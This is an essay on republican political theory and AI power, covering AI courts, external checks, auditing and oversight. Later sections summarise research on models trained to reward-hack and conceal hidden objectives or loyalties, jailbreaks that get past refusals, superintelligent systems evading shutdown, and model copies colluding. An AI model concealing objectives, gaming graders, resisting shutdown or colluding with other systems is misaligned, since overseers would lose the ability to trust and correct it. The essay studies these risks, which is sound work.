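In Posner and Saran's car accident experiment, the best models followed the law far more often than human judges did. An AI court could therefore give many people better rulings than they get now, even if the company behind it could alter any of them. Suppose Ben's town sets up such a court, and the company has never interfered with a ruling. The court orders the owner of Ben's market to readmit him, as the law entitles him to be. Does that ruling make up for the company's power over him?

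### Cancelling, outweighing and excusing

Someone who says that fair outcomes make up for domination could mean that good rulings cancel the domination, so a company that never misuses its power doesn't dominate Ben. They could mean that good rulings outweigh the domination, which is real but worth putting up with. Or they could mean that good rulings excuse it, so nobody deserves blame for leaving the company with this power.

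Republicans define domination by what a power holder could do, so on their view using the power well can't remove it, and even a kindly master dominates his slaves. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lovett denies that self-restraint reduces domination at all, and Pettit makes an exception only for something like a deep-seated neurosis that leaves the holder unable to interfere. In Pettit's example from Ibsen's *A Doll's House*, Torvald's goodwill towards his wife Nora would not end the power the law gives him over her.

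A definition can't settle the matter, though, because other philosophers define domination differently. Eva Kittay thinks someone who looks after a helpless relative has great power over the relative but dominates them only by abusing it. Samuel Arnold and John Harris think power is not arbitrary when it serves the interests people share as citizens. On either view, a court that always ruled correctly might not dominate Ben, whoever controlled it.

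Lovett objects that if domination just means failing to serve the common good, we have no separate reason to worry about it. Under that definition, Ben would also have to know whether a ruling was correct before he could say whether the company dominated him. He can't always tell, which is one of his reasons for objecting to its power. Kittay's view is more persuasive about families, where affection often restrains people, than about a company Ben has never dealt with.

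Even if fair outcomes can't cancel out domination, the character of whoever holds the power can still matter. The political theorist Melvin Rogers finds that black American writers of the nineteenth century, such as David Walker and Maria Stewart, wanted white Americans to change their attitudes as well as lose their arbitrary power. Goodwill can be valuable for its own sake without removing that power.

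Pettit's view leaves room for other goods to outweigh domination, because he says only that the domination of a choice is bad as far as it goes. *Freedom as non-domination* (McBride, 2015) describes his moral framework as a "freedom-centred consequentialism", in which the state should promote non-domination. Because non-domination is a goal in this framework, the state may accept some domination to prevent more, which a strict constraint would forbid whatever the benefit. For example, a government might give police loosely controlled powers for a month to break up a gang that terrorises a whole district.

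This doesn't yet allow a town to accept domination in return for accurate rulings, because so far domination can only be weighed against other domination. A town could make that trade if accuracy also matters in its own right. Pettit leaves room for this. McBride notes that Pettit calls his theory "ecumenical", meaning that it doesn't exclude other values. Accurate rulings also protect people from domination. If the AI court is better at making market owners obey the law, it frees Ben from his market owner while subjecting him to the company. A republican then has to compare many local powers with one power over the whole town, and it isn't obvious which is worse.

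Excuses matter less than they may seem to, because a complaint about domination need not accuse anyone. Pettit warns that the urge to find culprits can distract us from rebuilding institutions. Even if the company had behaved perfectly and the council had no better court to choose, leaving both blameless, Ben could still ask the council to change the arrangement. The council would no longer be excused once a better court became available.

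### Arneson on results, Lazar on authority

The philosopher Richard Arneson thinks that only results justify a procedure. In *Defending the purely instrumental account of democratic legitimacy* (2003), he agrees, with some qualifications, that a legitimate government today must be democratic. But he thinks democracy is legitimate, when it is, because over time it produces better consequences for people than any feasible alternative. Applied to courts, this suggests that a town should have whichever court treats people best in the long run, and that who controls the court matters only insofar as it affects how people are treated.

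A common objection is that people are equals and so have a right to an equal say, whatever the results. *An argument against a basic right to democratic say* summarises Arneson's reply in a later essay. He argues that people differ greatly in political skill and in how hard they try to work out what justice requires, so the only reason to give everyone a say is that it has good effects, such as preventing corrupt elites from abusing their power.

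Arneson's view gives an unchecked AI court less support than it first appears to. He judges a procedure by its results over time, so a few good years prove little. He also compares it with every feasible alternative, which here includes an equally accurate AI court that the company couldn't tamper with. People who judge by results can also have strong reasons to fear concentrated power. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on democracy, John Stuart Mill thought that sharing power forces rulers to consider more people's interests. Bagg, in *Democracy and the Dispersion of Power*, wants to defend democracy by its effects because he thinks appeals to its intrinsic value help critics who would rather be ruled by the able. Arneson and Pettit disagree in practice only if an unchecked court would produce better results than every checked one.

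Lazar (2024), in *Automatic Authorities*, denies that good results are enough. He thinks that when some people exercise power over others, they raise objections based on freedom, equality and collective self-government, even if they use the power for noble ends. To answer these objections fully, they must meet three requirements:

- **Purpose:** they use the power for justified ends.
- **Procedure:** they use it in the right way. When the power is a power to govern, this usually means treating like cases alike, letting people understand and contest decisions, and being open to review and dismissal.
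- **Authority:** they are the right people to hold it. The more an institution matters in people's lives, the more its authority should come from them.

The AI court might meet the requirement of purpose very well. But it fails on procedure if the company can change a ruling without a hearing, and on authority if the people bound by the court's rulings never gave the company that role. Making the court more accurate won't fix either failure. Lazar accepts that the good someone does may override these objections, but the objections remain. In the same way, someone who breaks a promise to save a life does the right thing and still owes an apology. Lazar doesn't want to abolish this kind of power, and argues in *Governing the Algorithmic City* that people can properly govern through algorithms if they meet all three requirements.

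Lazar's best example comes from the Covid-19 pandemic. Health authorities hoped that phone apps could help trace people who had been near someone infectious. A central database of contacts would have helped human tracers but threatened privacy. To work well, the apps had to use a Bluetooth protocol that Google and Apple had developed, and the two companies chose a decentralised design that couldn't support manual tracing. Even if the companies struck the right balance, Lazar finds it deeply counterintuitive that they, rather than the health authorities of democratic countries, had the authority to decide.

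Arneson could answer that this intuition is about results. Perhaps we object because companies that can settle one such question can also settle the next, and may do it badly. The example can't rule out this explanation, because it is hard to feel certain that two real companies will always choose well. But Lazar's view explains why someone who thought the companies had chosen correctly might still want them to have asked.

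### Lotteries, elections and trials

Whether a fair result can make up for domination also depends on what makes the result fair. Suppose thirty traders want ten market pitches, and the town draws lots. The result is fair because the draw was fair. This is pure procedural justice, as in Rawls's example of a series of fair bets.

Suppose the company that runs the draw could have chosen the winners itself but didn't. The ten winners have a fair claim to their pitches. But the fairness of the result can't compensate the traders for the company's power, because the result is fair only in that the draw took place. Drawing names from a hat would have been just as fair, so the town can't count fairness as an additional benefit of using the company. Other benefits could still outweigh the power. If the software saved a lot of money, a town might reasonably accept it for market pitches, though probably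 not for choosing who gets a scarce medical treatment.

Markets are similar, because Rawls treats the distribution of income as a case of pure procedural justice only when the background institutions are just. If one supplier can refuse to serve customers or cheat them at will, those institutions are already defective, and customers can't assume that the prices they pay are fair. Low prices are still a benefit, and people may care more about them than about the supplier's power.

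Vote counting has an independent standard, the number of votes each candidate actually received. If a machine counts more accurately than tired volunteers do, a town can sensibly weigh that gain against the power of whoever controls the machine. There may be no such standard for who ought to win. Some people think the right winner is simply whoever gets the most votes. On that view, a company that slanted its assistant's answers can't make up for it by pointing to how good the new government is. Others think that some governments are better than others whatever the voters say. They do have an independent standard, but citizens disagree about it, which is much of the reason for holding a vote. A company that claimed to have improved the result would be relying on its own answer to a question the voters were supposed to decide.

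Almost everyone accepts an independent standard for judging the outcome of a criminal trial, so we can at least imagine counting a court's mistakes. It then makes sense to ask how many mistakes would justify giving someone uncontrolled power.

### Two courts

Suppose a town must choose between an ordinary court and an AI court controlled by a company. The ordinary court rules correctly in 90% of cases, and nobody has uncontrolled power over it. The AI court rules correctly in 96% of cases if the company leaves it alone, but in only 50% if the company interferes, which is no better than a coin toss.

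Let p be the chance that the company interferes in any one case. The AI court's expected accuracy is

0.96 × (1 − p) + 0.50 × p = 0.96 − 0.46p.

This is greater than 0.90 if p is less than 0.06 ÷ 0.46, or about 13%.

| Chance of interference | Correct rulings per 1,000 by the AI court | Correct rulings per 1,000 by the ordinary court |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 960 | 900 |
| 1% | 955 | 900 |
| 5% | 937 | 900 |
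| 13% | 900 | 900 |
| 20% | 868 | 900 |

The break-even point depends on how much damage interference does. If the company's interference always produced the wrong ruling, the AI court would be more accurate only when p was below about 6%.

Average accuracy doesn't show how the wrong rulings are distributed. Suppose that ten of every thousand cases involve the company, and it interferes in all ten and no others. Then p is 1% overall, and the AI court gets about 955 cases right. But the company's opponents can expect five wrong rulings in their ten cases, compared with one in the ordinary court. Even someone who cares only about accuracy should therefore send those ten cases to the ordinary court.

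It is also hard to know p. If an auditor could detect interference and found none in 22 cases chosen at random, the town could be about 95% confident that the company had interfered in fewer than 13% of cases so far. But the town would still know little about what the company will do when it has more to gain.

Suppose, though, that p really is 1% in every kind of case. Pettit would still object to the AI court, because the company could alter any of the thousand rulings, whether p is 20% or zero. Even the 955 people who get the right ruling have it only because the company let it stand. Pettit's objection shows that the AI court has a drawback that the accuracy figures leave out, and republicans can disagree about how much that drawback should count. The objection doesn't prove that the town should choose the ordinary court, which would give 55 more people in every thousand the wrong ruling.

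#### Putting non-domination first

On a priority view, the town should first minimise domination and use accuracy only to break ties. It should therefore choose the ordinary court even if p is zero and this means 60 more wrong rulings per thousand. That is very hard to defend if some of those rulings send innocent people to prison. Applied strictly, the view would also justify any number of mistakes for a tiny reduction in someone's power. It may not even clearly support the ordinary court if that court's mistakes leave people like Ben under the power of a landlord or employer.

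#### Setting a minimum

On a threshold view, the town must first make sure people have enough protection from domination, and can then choose on other grounds. This view fits Pettit's own theory best, because his eyeball test requires enough protection, not perfect protection. Whether the town should use the AI court then depends on what the court can do to people. The town could use it for parking fines, where even a hostile company couldn't do much to anyone, but not for prison sentences or evictions, however accurate it was.

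A threshold seems sensible, but it will be somewhat arbitrary, and a court that falls just short of it might be far more accurate than one that just passes. Small powers can also add up. A company that can cancel or impose every parking fine in a country has little power over each driver, but it could help a favoured delivery firm or punish a newspaper's staff. The threshold has to account for what the holder could do with all the cases together.

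#### Giving domination a weight

On a weighing view, domination is one drawback among others. Suppose the town decides that freedom from the company's power is worth d percentage points of accuracy. It should then choose the AI court if 6 − 46p is greater than d. If d is two, p, the chance that the company interferes, must be below about 8.7%. If d is four, the limit falls to about 4.3%, and if d is six or more, the town should always choose the ordinary court.

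The weighing view avoids the harshness of the priority view and the sudden jump of the threshold view, but it needs a value for d, and there is no obvious way to set it. The value should presumably be higher if the court can imprison people, if it hears every case in the country, or if the town would struggle to take the power back. Combining two of the views looks more promising than relying on any one. The town could rule out uncontrolled power over people's most serious interests in all but desperate circumstances, and weigh such power against accuracy in other cases.

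All three views would prefer a third court that was as accurate as the AI court but without the company's uncontrolled power. Even a slightly less accurate third court would change the comparison. If it ruled correctly in 94% of cases, the AI court would have to beat 94% rather than 90%, which it could do only if p were below about 4.3%.

### What people will pay to keep control

Economists have tried to measure how much people value making their own decisions, which might seem to provide a figure for d. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, had people choose between keeping a decision and delegating it. The researchers found the point at which each person was just willing to delegate, then measured how much that person valued the gamble under each option. If the gamble from delegating was worth more, the difference shows what the person would give up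 to keep control.

Neri and Rommeswinkel (2014), in *Decision Rights*, report that this value was higher when more money was at stake and when the two people's interests were more closely aligned. The second result is surprising, because one might expect people to care less about control when the other person wants much the same things. Bartling and colleagues couldn't tell whether people wanted to affect someone else's earnings or to stop someone else from affecting their own.

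Neri and Rommeswinkel designed an experiment to separate these motives. One player in each pair bid for the right to make a choice that would determine both players' earnings. If the bid failed, the other player chose. Winning the right also reduced the bidder's uncertainty, so Neri and Rommeswinkel measured attitudes to risk separately and allowed for them. On average, participants valued the right itself at about 20% of the difference between the best and worst payoffs. A dislike of having someone else determine their earnings best explained the behaviour of 56% to 77% of participants, depending on the analysis. There was only weak evidence that participants enjoyed choosing or having power over others.

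Other experiments suggest that these preferences vary a good deal. Pikulina and Tergiman (2020), in *The Role of Non-Interference in Preferences for Autonomy in Pay*, found that most people would not pay to reduce others' interference in their pay when doing so brought no practical benefit, though a minority gave up a meaningful share of their pay for it. Dykstra, Exley and Niederle (2022), in *When Do Individuals Give Up Agency?*, found that people gave up a choice more readily when they were less sure what they would choose, partly because this spared them from deciding. *Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship* cites a study in which people refused to use algorithms that predicted much better than they did, unless they could slightly adjust the result.

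The experiments measure what people will give up to make a decision themselves, and litigants don't decide their own cases in either court, so we can't conclude from them that d is 20 points. If it were, it would far exceed the six-point gap between the courts, and the town should always choose the ordinary court. Neri and Rommeswinkel also discuss a study by Iris Bohnet and Richard Zeckhauser that is closer to the town's choice. People in that study wanted better odds before letting another person determine their payoff than before leaving it to a random device. This suggests that people may mind a loss more when it depends on somebody's will, as it would if the company interfered. Bohnet and Zeckhauser attribute the difference to a fear of betrayal, whereas Neri and Rommeswinkel suspect a dislike of interference.

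The experiments also don't test what people would pay to be rid of a power that nobody uses. Like Pettit's idea of domination, Neri and Rommeswinkel's idea of interference depends on whether the result would have been different if the other player had wanted something else. But when a bid failed, the other player actually made the choice. Nobody in the experiment was in Anna's position, free to trade for years under an owner who could stop her at any time.

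Even a perfect experiment would measure what people want, not what others owe them. A slave who has grown used to her master might pay nothing for her freedom, and a poor litigant can't bid as much as a rich one. People who don't mind the company's power also can't accept it on behalf of everyone else the court binds. But the experiments can cast doubt on the claim that people care only about outcomes, because many participants gave up money to keep a decision out of someone else's hands, although Pikulina and Tergiman's results show that others wouldn't.

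### When refusing costs lives

The argument for accepting uncontrolled power is strongest in an emergency. Suppose a flood cuts off a city, and a company offers an AI system to direct the rescue boats, on condition that nobody else can overrule it. Officials expect 300 people to drown if they direct the boats themselves and 100 if they accept the offer. They have no time to negotiate or find another system.

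A strict priority view would require them to refuse, which seems a good reason to reject it. Pettit's theory doesn't require this, since saving 200 lives can outweigh a few days of domination. Republicans can also defend accepting in their own terms, because people who drown have no choices left to protect. The survivors would have spent those days under the company's power, but nearly all of them would presumably think it worth it.

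The emergency doesn't give the company a right to keep this power. In *Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2008) considers the old argument that experts should rule because nobody would put a life-and-death medical decision to a vote. Estlund answers that a doctor's right to treat us comes mainly from our consent, not from expertise. We might add that a doctor may operate on an unconscious patient without asking, but has to ask once the patient wakes up. Similarly, the flood may justify letting the company direct the boats this week, but not letting it run the city's ambulances next year.

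Emergency powers sometimes outlast the need for them. If the city dismisses its own dispatchers after the flood, it may be unable to refuse the company next time. An unused power can also survive because nobody has an urgent reason to abolish it, as the Dutch minister's did for decades.

An appeal to urgency doesn't always support whoever holds the power, either. Lives were at stake in the pandemic too, but Google and Apple's decision limited what the health authorities could do. Someone who believed that central databases would have saved more people could argue that, given the urgency, the companies should have given way.

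The question is harder when the emergency never ends. Suppose an AI system that only its developer can control diagnoses patients so well that it saves thousands of lives every year, and no system that others can control does nearly as well. A weighing view would probably imply that a country should use it. The usual threshold would rule it out, because the developer has power over people's most serious interests, unless the threshold has an exception for cases where people would die without the system. But with that exception, a country might live indefinitely under power it cannot control, because there could be a new good reason to allow it every year.

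In both cases, the officials may have only the holder's word that no safer arrangement would save as many lives. The holder has an interest in saying so and may be the only one able to test the claim. If a developer refuses a check that would not reduce the number of lives saved, people have reason to doubt its benevolence. But some checks would slow the system down, and even a developer that wanted to save as many people as possible might refuse those.

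## Which checks end domination, and which only make abuse less likely

Suppose the developer of the diagnosis system now promises never to tamper with a diagnosis and hires a firm to confirm that it hasn't. Patients are probably safer than before, but they still depend on the developer's will if it can drop the promise and dismiss the firm whenever it likes. Pettit thinks that almost nothing reduces domination except an external check, which is a restraint that the holder of a power can't remove at will.

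### Self-restraint

Pettit wants checks that remove the option of interfering, replace it with another, or put it "cognitively off the menu", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him. A lock removes an option, and a heavy enough penalty may stop people from even considering it. A moral conviction doesn't count because, as Pettit points out in the same passage, which Simpson quotes at more length, someone who believes interference is wrong may still do it out of weakness or malice. Law can protect people whatever the powerful feel. Pettit compares it to antibodies, which make someone immune just by being in the blood.

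Melvin Rogers wants attitudes to change as well as powers. He thinks external checks may be enough against a tyrant who accepts that his subjects are fully human. But American slavery rested on a belief in black inferiority, and penalties could restrain white Americans without changing that belief. Companies probably have a similar problem, because no set of rules covers every case and staff who despise their users will find the cases the rules miss.

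Kolodny relies more on how officials behave. He thinks officials can hold power without ranking above other citizens if they meet certain conditions. Impersonal reasons must justify their power and guide how they use it. Their decisions must apply to themselves too, citizens must have equal opportunity to influence those decisions, and officials must answer to citizens without citizens having to answer to them. Pettit asks whether a constitution forces officials to meet these conditions or they merely choose to. An AI company could adopt most of the conditions as a published policy, and a legislature could pass the same text as a statute, but the company could repeal only the policy.

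### Rules that nobody voted for

Lovett's procedural account requires only effective public rules. He tests it on an imagined society in which one group has overwhelming power. The weaker groups can't challenge its power, so they ask only for its privileges to be written down and enforced by independent judges. The powerful group agrees because the rules will favour it anyway. In his earlier work, Lovett held that this arrangement reduces domination. He even accepted that apartheid might have stopped dominating people if officials had strictly followed explicit rules, though it would still have oppressed them.

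Many readers will find that hard to accept, and the philosopher Christopher McCammon's work suggests why. If a new rule stops Adam from whipping Bill but lets him put Bill in the stocks, Adam alone no longer decides what happens to Bill. But if only Adam's group writes the rules, Bill is subject to the group's judgement instead of Adam's.

Lovett and Pettit would agree that a code of conduct doesn't end domination if the developer can rewrite it overnight, because such a code doesn't reliably constrain anyone. They would disagree about strict rules that outsiders enforce but the people affected can't change. If the United States published clear rules on when it may withdraw an AI model, and courts enforced them, a user in Lisbon would have most of what Lovett asks for. On Pettit's view, that user would still be subject to whoever writes American law. Such rules seem to be a gain, since they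 limit what anyone can do to the user. But whoever writes the rules would still have power over the user, and only giving the user some share of control over that power would address this.

### Seven measures compared

The table applies Pettit's test to measures that companies and governments already use or have proposed.

| Measure | Who can remove it | Effect on the holder's power |
|---|---|---|
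| A company's own policy | The company | Leaves the power intact but makes misuse less likely |
| A model trained to refuse some requests | Anyone who can retrain it | Restrains deployers and users more than the developer |
| An outside auditor | The company, unless a law protects the auditor | Makes exposure more likely |
| Several people must approve changes to the weights | Their employer, if they share one | Takes the power from each person, but perhaps not from the company |
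| Published weights | Nobody, once people have copies | Ends the power to withdraw or alter those copies |
| Rival suppliers | The rivals, by closing or colluding | Limits what the holder can do to customers who can switch |
| Law that independent courts enforce | The legislature | Can end the power if courts can detect and punish misuse |

A sincere company policy may prevent more harm this year than a statute that nobody enforces, so this division doesn't rank the checks by usefulness. Law also depends on some of the other measures. A ban on secretly slanting answers achieves little if nobody can find the slant. Even when an auditor finds it, little changes if the company is free to ignore the report.

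Dividing control over the weights works only if the people who share it are independent. Simpson gives the example of a nuclear launch that requires a president, a defence minister and a general to turn their keys together. Suppose a change to a model needs approval from any three of five key-holders, and each independently has a 10% chance of approving an improper change. An improper change would then pass about 0.9% of the time. If all five would do whatever their chief executive asked, and there were a 10% chance that the executive would ask for an improper change, it would pass 10% of the time. Giving some keys to people outside the company would therefore help more than adding keys inside it, though it would also slow urgent repairs.

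### Can a model check the company that trained it?

In the January 2026 version of its constitution for Claude, Anthropic addresses the worry that rulers may no longer need human helpers. It asks Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate seizures of power have always needed, and to refuse to help with one even if Anthropic asks. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for model behaviour, includes some rules that deployers and users cannot override. In the Spec, OpenAI also commits not to let people use its models to undermine human autonomy or participation in civic life.

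These refusals can be an external check on a deployer. If the owner of Ben's market ran an assistant that refused to mislead him, she couldn't retrain it herself to comply. The refusals are a much weaker check on the developer, because Anthropic also asks Claude not to resist retraining or shutdown. If Anthropic's leadership were guilty of extreme misconduct, Claude should stop helping, but it should not deceive or sabotage anyone. There is a good reason for these limits, since a model that nobody could correct would itself hold unchecked power. But they mean Claude's refusal would constrain Anthropic only until Anthropic trained a model that complied. The constitution also doesn't fully cover some models that Anthropic trains for specialised uses.

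A model's refusal to assist with abuse could still make abuse less likely, even if the developer can retrain the model to comply. Retraining takes time and needs staff, some of whom might object or warn the public. The refusal would also make it harder for an employee to misuse the model secretly. If an outside body had to approve every new version before anyone could use it, the developer could no longer remove the refusal at will, so the refusal would restrain the developer too.

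Simpson wonders in passing whether machines might one day protect people without anyone intending it, which no human protector can do. Pettit makes an exception for someone whose neurosis leaves them unable to interfere, and this suggests another possibility, that training could make a model incapable of certain acts. Present training doesn't go that far. People keep finding wordings that get past a model's refusals, so the refusals look more like strong habits than incapacities.

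### What an auditor can find

Auditors need a way to detect a hidden loyalty before they can expose it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested this at Anthropic in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to exploit supposed flaws in the automated graders that developers use in training, and to conceal that it was doing so. For example, the model learned that graders gave higher scores to recipes containing chocolate, so it added chocolate where it didn't belong. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found it, but the fourth, which could only exchange messages with the model, did not.

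The study covered only one model and four teams, so the fourth team may just have been less skilful or less lucky. It also can't separate the value of access to the weights from that of access to the training data. Bricken, Wang and colleagues later had an AI agent investigate the same model, in *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025). A single investigation found the objective 13% of the time, and pooling the findings of many investigations raised this to 42%.

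*AuditBench* (Sheshadri and colleagues, 2026) covers 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, including secret loyalty to a country. An AI investigator did best with tools for questioning the model, although tools for looking inside it sometimes helped. The behaviour was much harder to detect in models trained on examples of it than in models trained on documents describing it. So access to the weights may be valuable but not enough, and someone who wanted to hide a loyalty could choose the training method that hides it best.

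Rare behaviour is particularly hard to find from outside. Suppose a hidden loyalty affects one conversation in 100,000. An auditor who samples 10,000 ordinary conversations has about a 10% chance of including an affected one. For a 95% chance, the auditor would need to sample about 300,000, and would still have to recognise the slant.

All three studies also had honest hosts. In a real audit, a company with something to hide could leave out the incriminating training data or hand over a different model from the one it sells. An auditor therefore needs a legal right to see the full training data and the model actually being sold.

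Maas (2022), in *Machine learning and power relations*, gives the republican argument for external checks on AI developers. Making developers and the people affected by their systems equally powerful is unrealistic, so Maas looks for ways to hold developers to account. Internal checks leave the judgement with the people whose power is in question, and companies have used ethics guidelines as marketing. Maas also admits that it is unclear what an effective audit would look like. The studies of hidden objectives have begun to answer the technical part of that question, but they don't address who should employ the auditor.

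### The White House accord

In September 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with President Trump that relies partly on outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, but the White House is considering giving it legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. On 3 December, the companies agreed that each would form an internal safety team and hire an auditor by the end of the year. By 31 January 2027, each will set minimum standards for its internal controls and "aim" to have an independent committee of its board review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

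The milestones leave open who chooses the auditor, who pays, and who can dismiss them. The companies promised to "hire an external auditor", as quoted by Reuters in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, so presumably each company will choose and pay its own. If it can also replace an auditor who causes trouble, the auditor will be about as secure as the Scottish temporary sheriffs were. A public body could instead choose the auditors, pay them from a levy on the companies, and give them fixed terms and a right to publish their findings.

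The auditors' brief matters as much as their independence. They are to monitor "model safety", and the companies' new controls should "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". Those controls address models that act against their developer's wishes. A model that quietly favoured its developer might pass, because the developer would expect that behaviour. Unless the auditors also look for such favouritism, the accord could strengthen the companies' control over their models without giving voters or litigants any control over the companies.

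No court can enforce a voluntary promise of this kind, but officials could punish a company that broke it, for instance by withholding contracts. That would restrain the company but also leave it dependent on the officials' discretion, as Anthropic discovered in its dispute over military uses. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) mentions a planned ten-person board to oversee AI safety. The board would be a better check if the president couldn't remove its members at will.

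### Who checks the people who do the checking?

Courts and regulators can restrain a company, and citizens can restrain courts and regulators. But Simpson argues that citizens strong enough to do this are also strong enough to dominate any individual citizen, and that no further external check can stop them.

Simpson imagines a slave with three masters, any two of whom could overpower him, though none could do it alone. If one master wants to attack the slave and the other two are kind, each kind master clearly dominates him, because the attack would go ahead if either joined in. If all three are kind, Simpson thinks they still dominate the slave together, because he still has good reason to keep them happy. The two cases differ only in one master's attitude, and Pettit holds that a master's attitude makes no difference to domination.

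One could reply that, when all three masters are kind, none of them could harm the slave unless another master's wishes changed too. Simpson thinks Pettit can't consistently give this reply, because no single citizen can overthrow a government either, yet Pettit relies on citizens' power to resist one together. Simpson compares them to holidaymakers on a beach, who together have the power to rescue a swimmer by forming a chain, even before anyone has linked arms. If loosely connected people can have a joint power to rescue or resist, they can presumably also have a joint power to persecute.

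Keith Dowding observed that some coalition could always stop any individual from doing something, which political theorists call the coalition problem. Lovett and Pettit reply that people have a joint power only if they have a way to coordinate. Students could drive a professor out of a lecture hall, but a student who charged the lectern would have no reason to expect the others to follow. The diners and staff of an expensive restaurant, however, can count on one another's support in throwing out a homeless man who walks in. Lovett calls them a latent team, meaning a group that has solved the problem of acting together or is about to.

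Pettit's latest version of the reply relies on his point that citizens can act together only on the plans their constitution gives them. Citizens checking a government are like lifeguards, who have plans for only a few emergencies, while the town council that hires them can decide what to do about any new danger. The citizens have no plan for picking on a particular person, just as drivers who jointly avoid collisions by following the rules of the road have no joint plan for attacking cyclists.

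This answer works well for a crowd of strangers, but less well for three masters who could easily agree to act together. Simpson's example from rural India is even harder for it to handle. A Dalit man, from the group once called untouchable, draws water from a well that upper castes also use, in a village where people used to lynch Dalits for this. The villagers have since sincerely rejected caste. Lovett can say that they are no longer a latent team, because nobody who started an attack could expect support. But that is true only because of what the villagers now believe, so the man's freedom still seems to depend on their attitudes.

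Simpson concludes that everyone's freedom depends partly on other people's civic virtue. A republican could accept this about the last check in the chain and still care a great deal about the earlier ones. Millions of citizens with different interests would find it hard to combine against one person, but a few AI companies and officials who already meet to agree on common standards would find it much easier. Nothing suggests that these six companies intend to do so.

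### If everyone has the same power

Publishing a model's weights is one way to spread power more widely. But the philosopher Andreas Schmidt argued in 2018 that people can dominate each other even if they are equally powerful. For example, two equally matched gunslingers in a lawless place could each kill the other at any moment. Lovett accepted the argument and stopped treating unequal power as necessary for domination. Callum Zavos MacRae replies that the gunslingers depend on each other's arbitrary will but don't dominate each other, because complaints about domination have always been about unequal status.

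Open weights free a business from a developer that might withdraw or alter its model. They also let anyone with enough computing power retrain the model to drop its refusals and, if it is capable enough, use it to break into that business's computers. On Schmidt's view, this could replace one dominator with many, while on MacRae's it might end domination but leave everyone in danger. Power would still be unequal, since a criminal gang or a state can run far more copies of the model than a small shop can.

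How much this matters depends on what the model can do. Publishing a model that drafts letters gives its users independence at little risk to others. If the published model can find flaws in banking software, the law would have to restrain everyone who held a copy, and it couldn't recall the copies.

### When overseers can't keep up

Auditors, judges and voters must also be able to evaluate what they are checking. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that they cannot do this if an AI system is far more capable than they are. Rost imagines a superintelligent system that has a limited role in government and at least tries to do its job. Human institutions can suspend or replace it, and must regularly renew its authority.

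Oversight usually survives a gap in expertise. Legislators may find a central bank's reasoning hard to follow, for example, but they can check whether inflation is on target, question the bank's leaders and replace them. If one of these checks is weak, the others still work. Rost argues that with a vastly more capable AI system, all the checks would weaken together, because each relies on the overseers' ability to judge the system's performance. Perhaps only the system could even determine whether the overseers were measuring the right things.

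A legal power to switch the system off might not help. Rome could appoint a dictator in an emergency for at most six months, and Cincinnatus resigned after sixteen days. Rost thinks this worked because a dictator's advantage was limited and other Romans could hold him to his word. For shutdown to work, a superintelligent system would have to accept it willingly or be unable to avoid it. Willing acceptance is self-restraint, which Pettit thinks is not enough to end domination, and nobody has shown how to build restraints that such a system couldn't evade.

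Rost sometimes treats capability as if it were power over people. A system that could only write mathematical proofs for simple software to check would have little power over anyone, however brilliant it was. Overseers can also limit a system's access without understanding how it thinks, just as a bank can keep the vault key from a clerk who is cleverer than the manager. Rost argues more persuasively that such limits tend to erode. If the system does its first job well, legislatures will give it others, and in a crisis people will want it to exceed its mandate.

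Rost also considers the objection that a system citizens can't understand was bound to fail standards taken from democratic theory. Rost replies that the same standards produce mixed results when applied to central banks, emergency powers and the European Commission, so not everything fails them. That reply is fair, although people can understand all of those institutions if they try.

As one remedy, Rost suggests having several AI systems with different objectives check one another. This raises the same problem as Simpson's three masters. If no system could harm people without another's help, people's safety would depend on how easily the systems could combine. Copies of one model might combine without exchanging a message, because they tend to act alike. Systems from rival developers, communicating only through channels that people could read, would be less likely to form a latent team,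 but their overseers would still need to recognise an agreement if they saw one.
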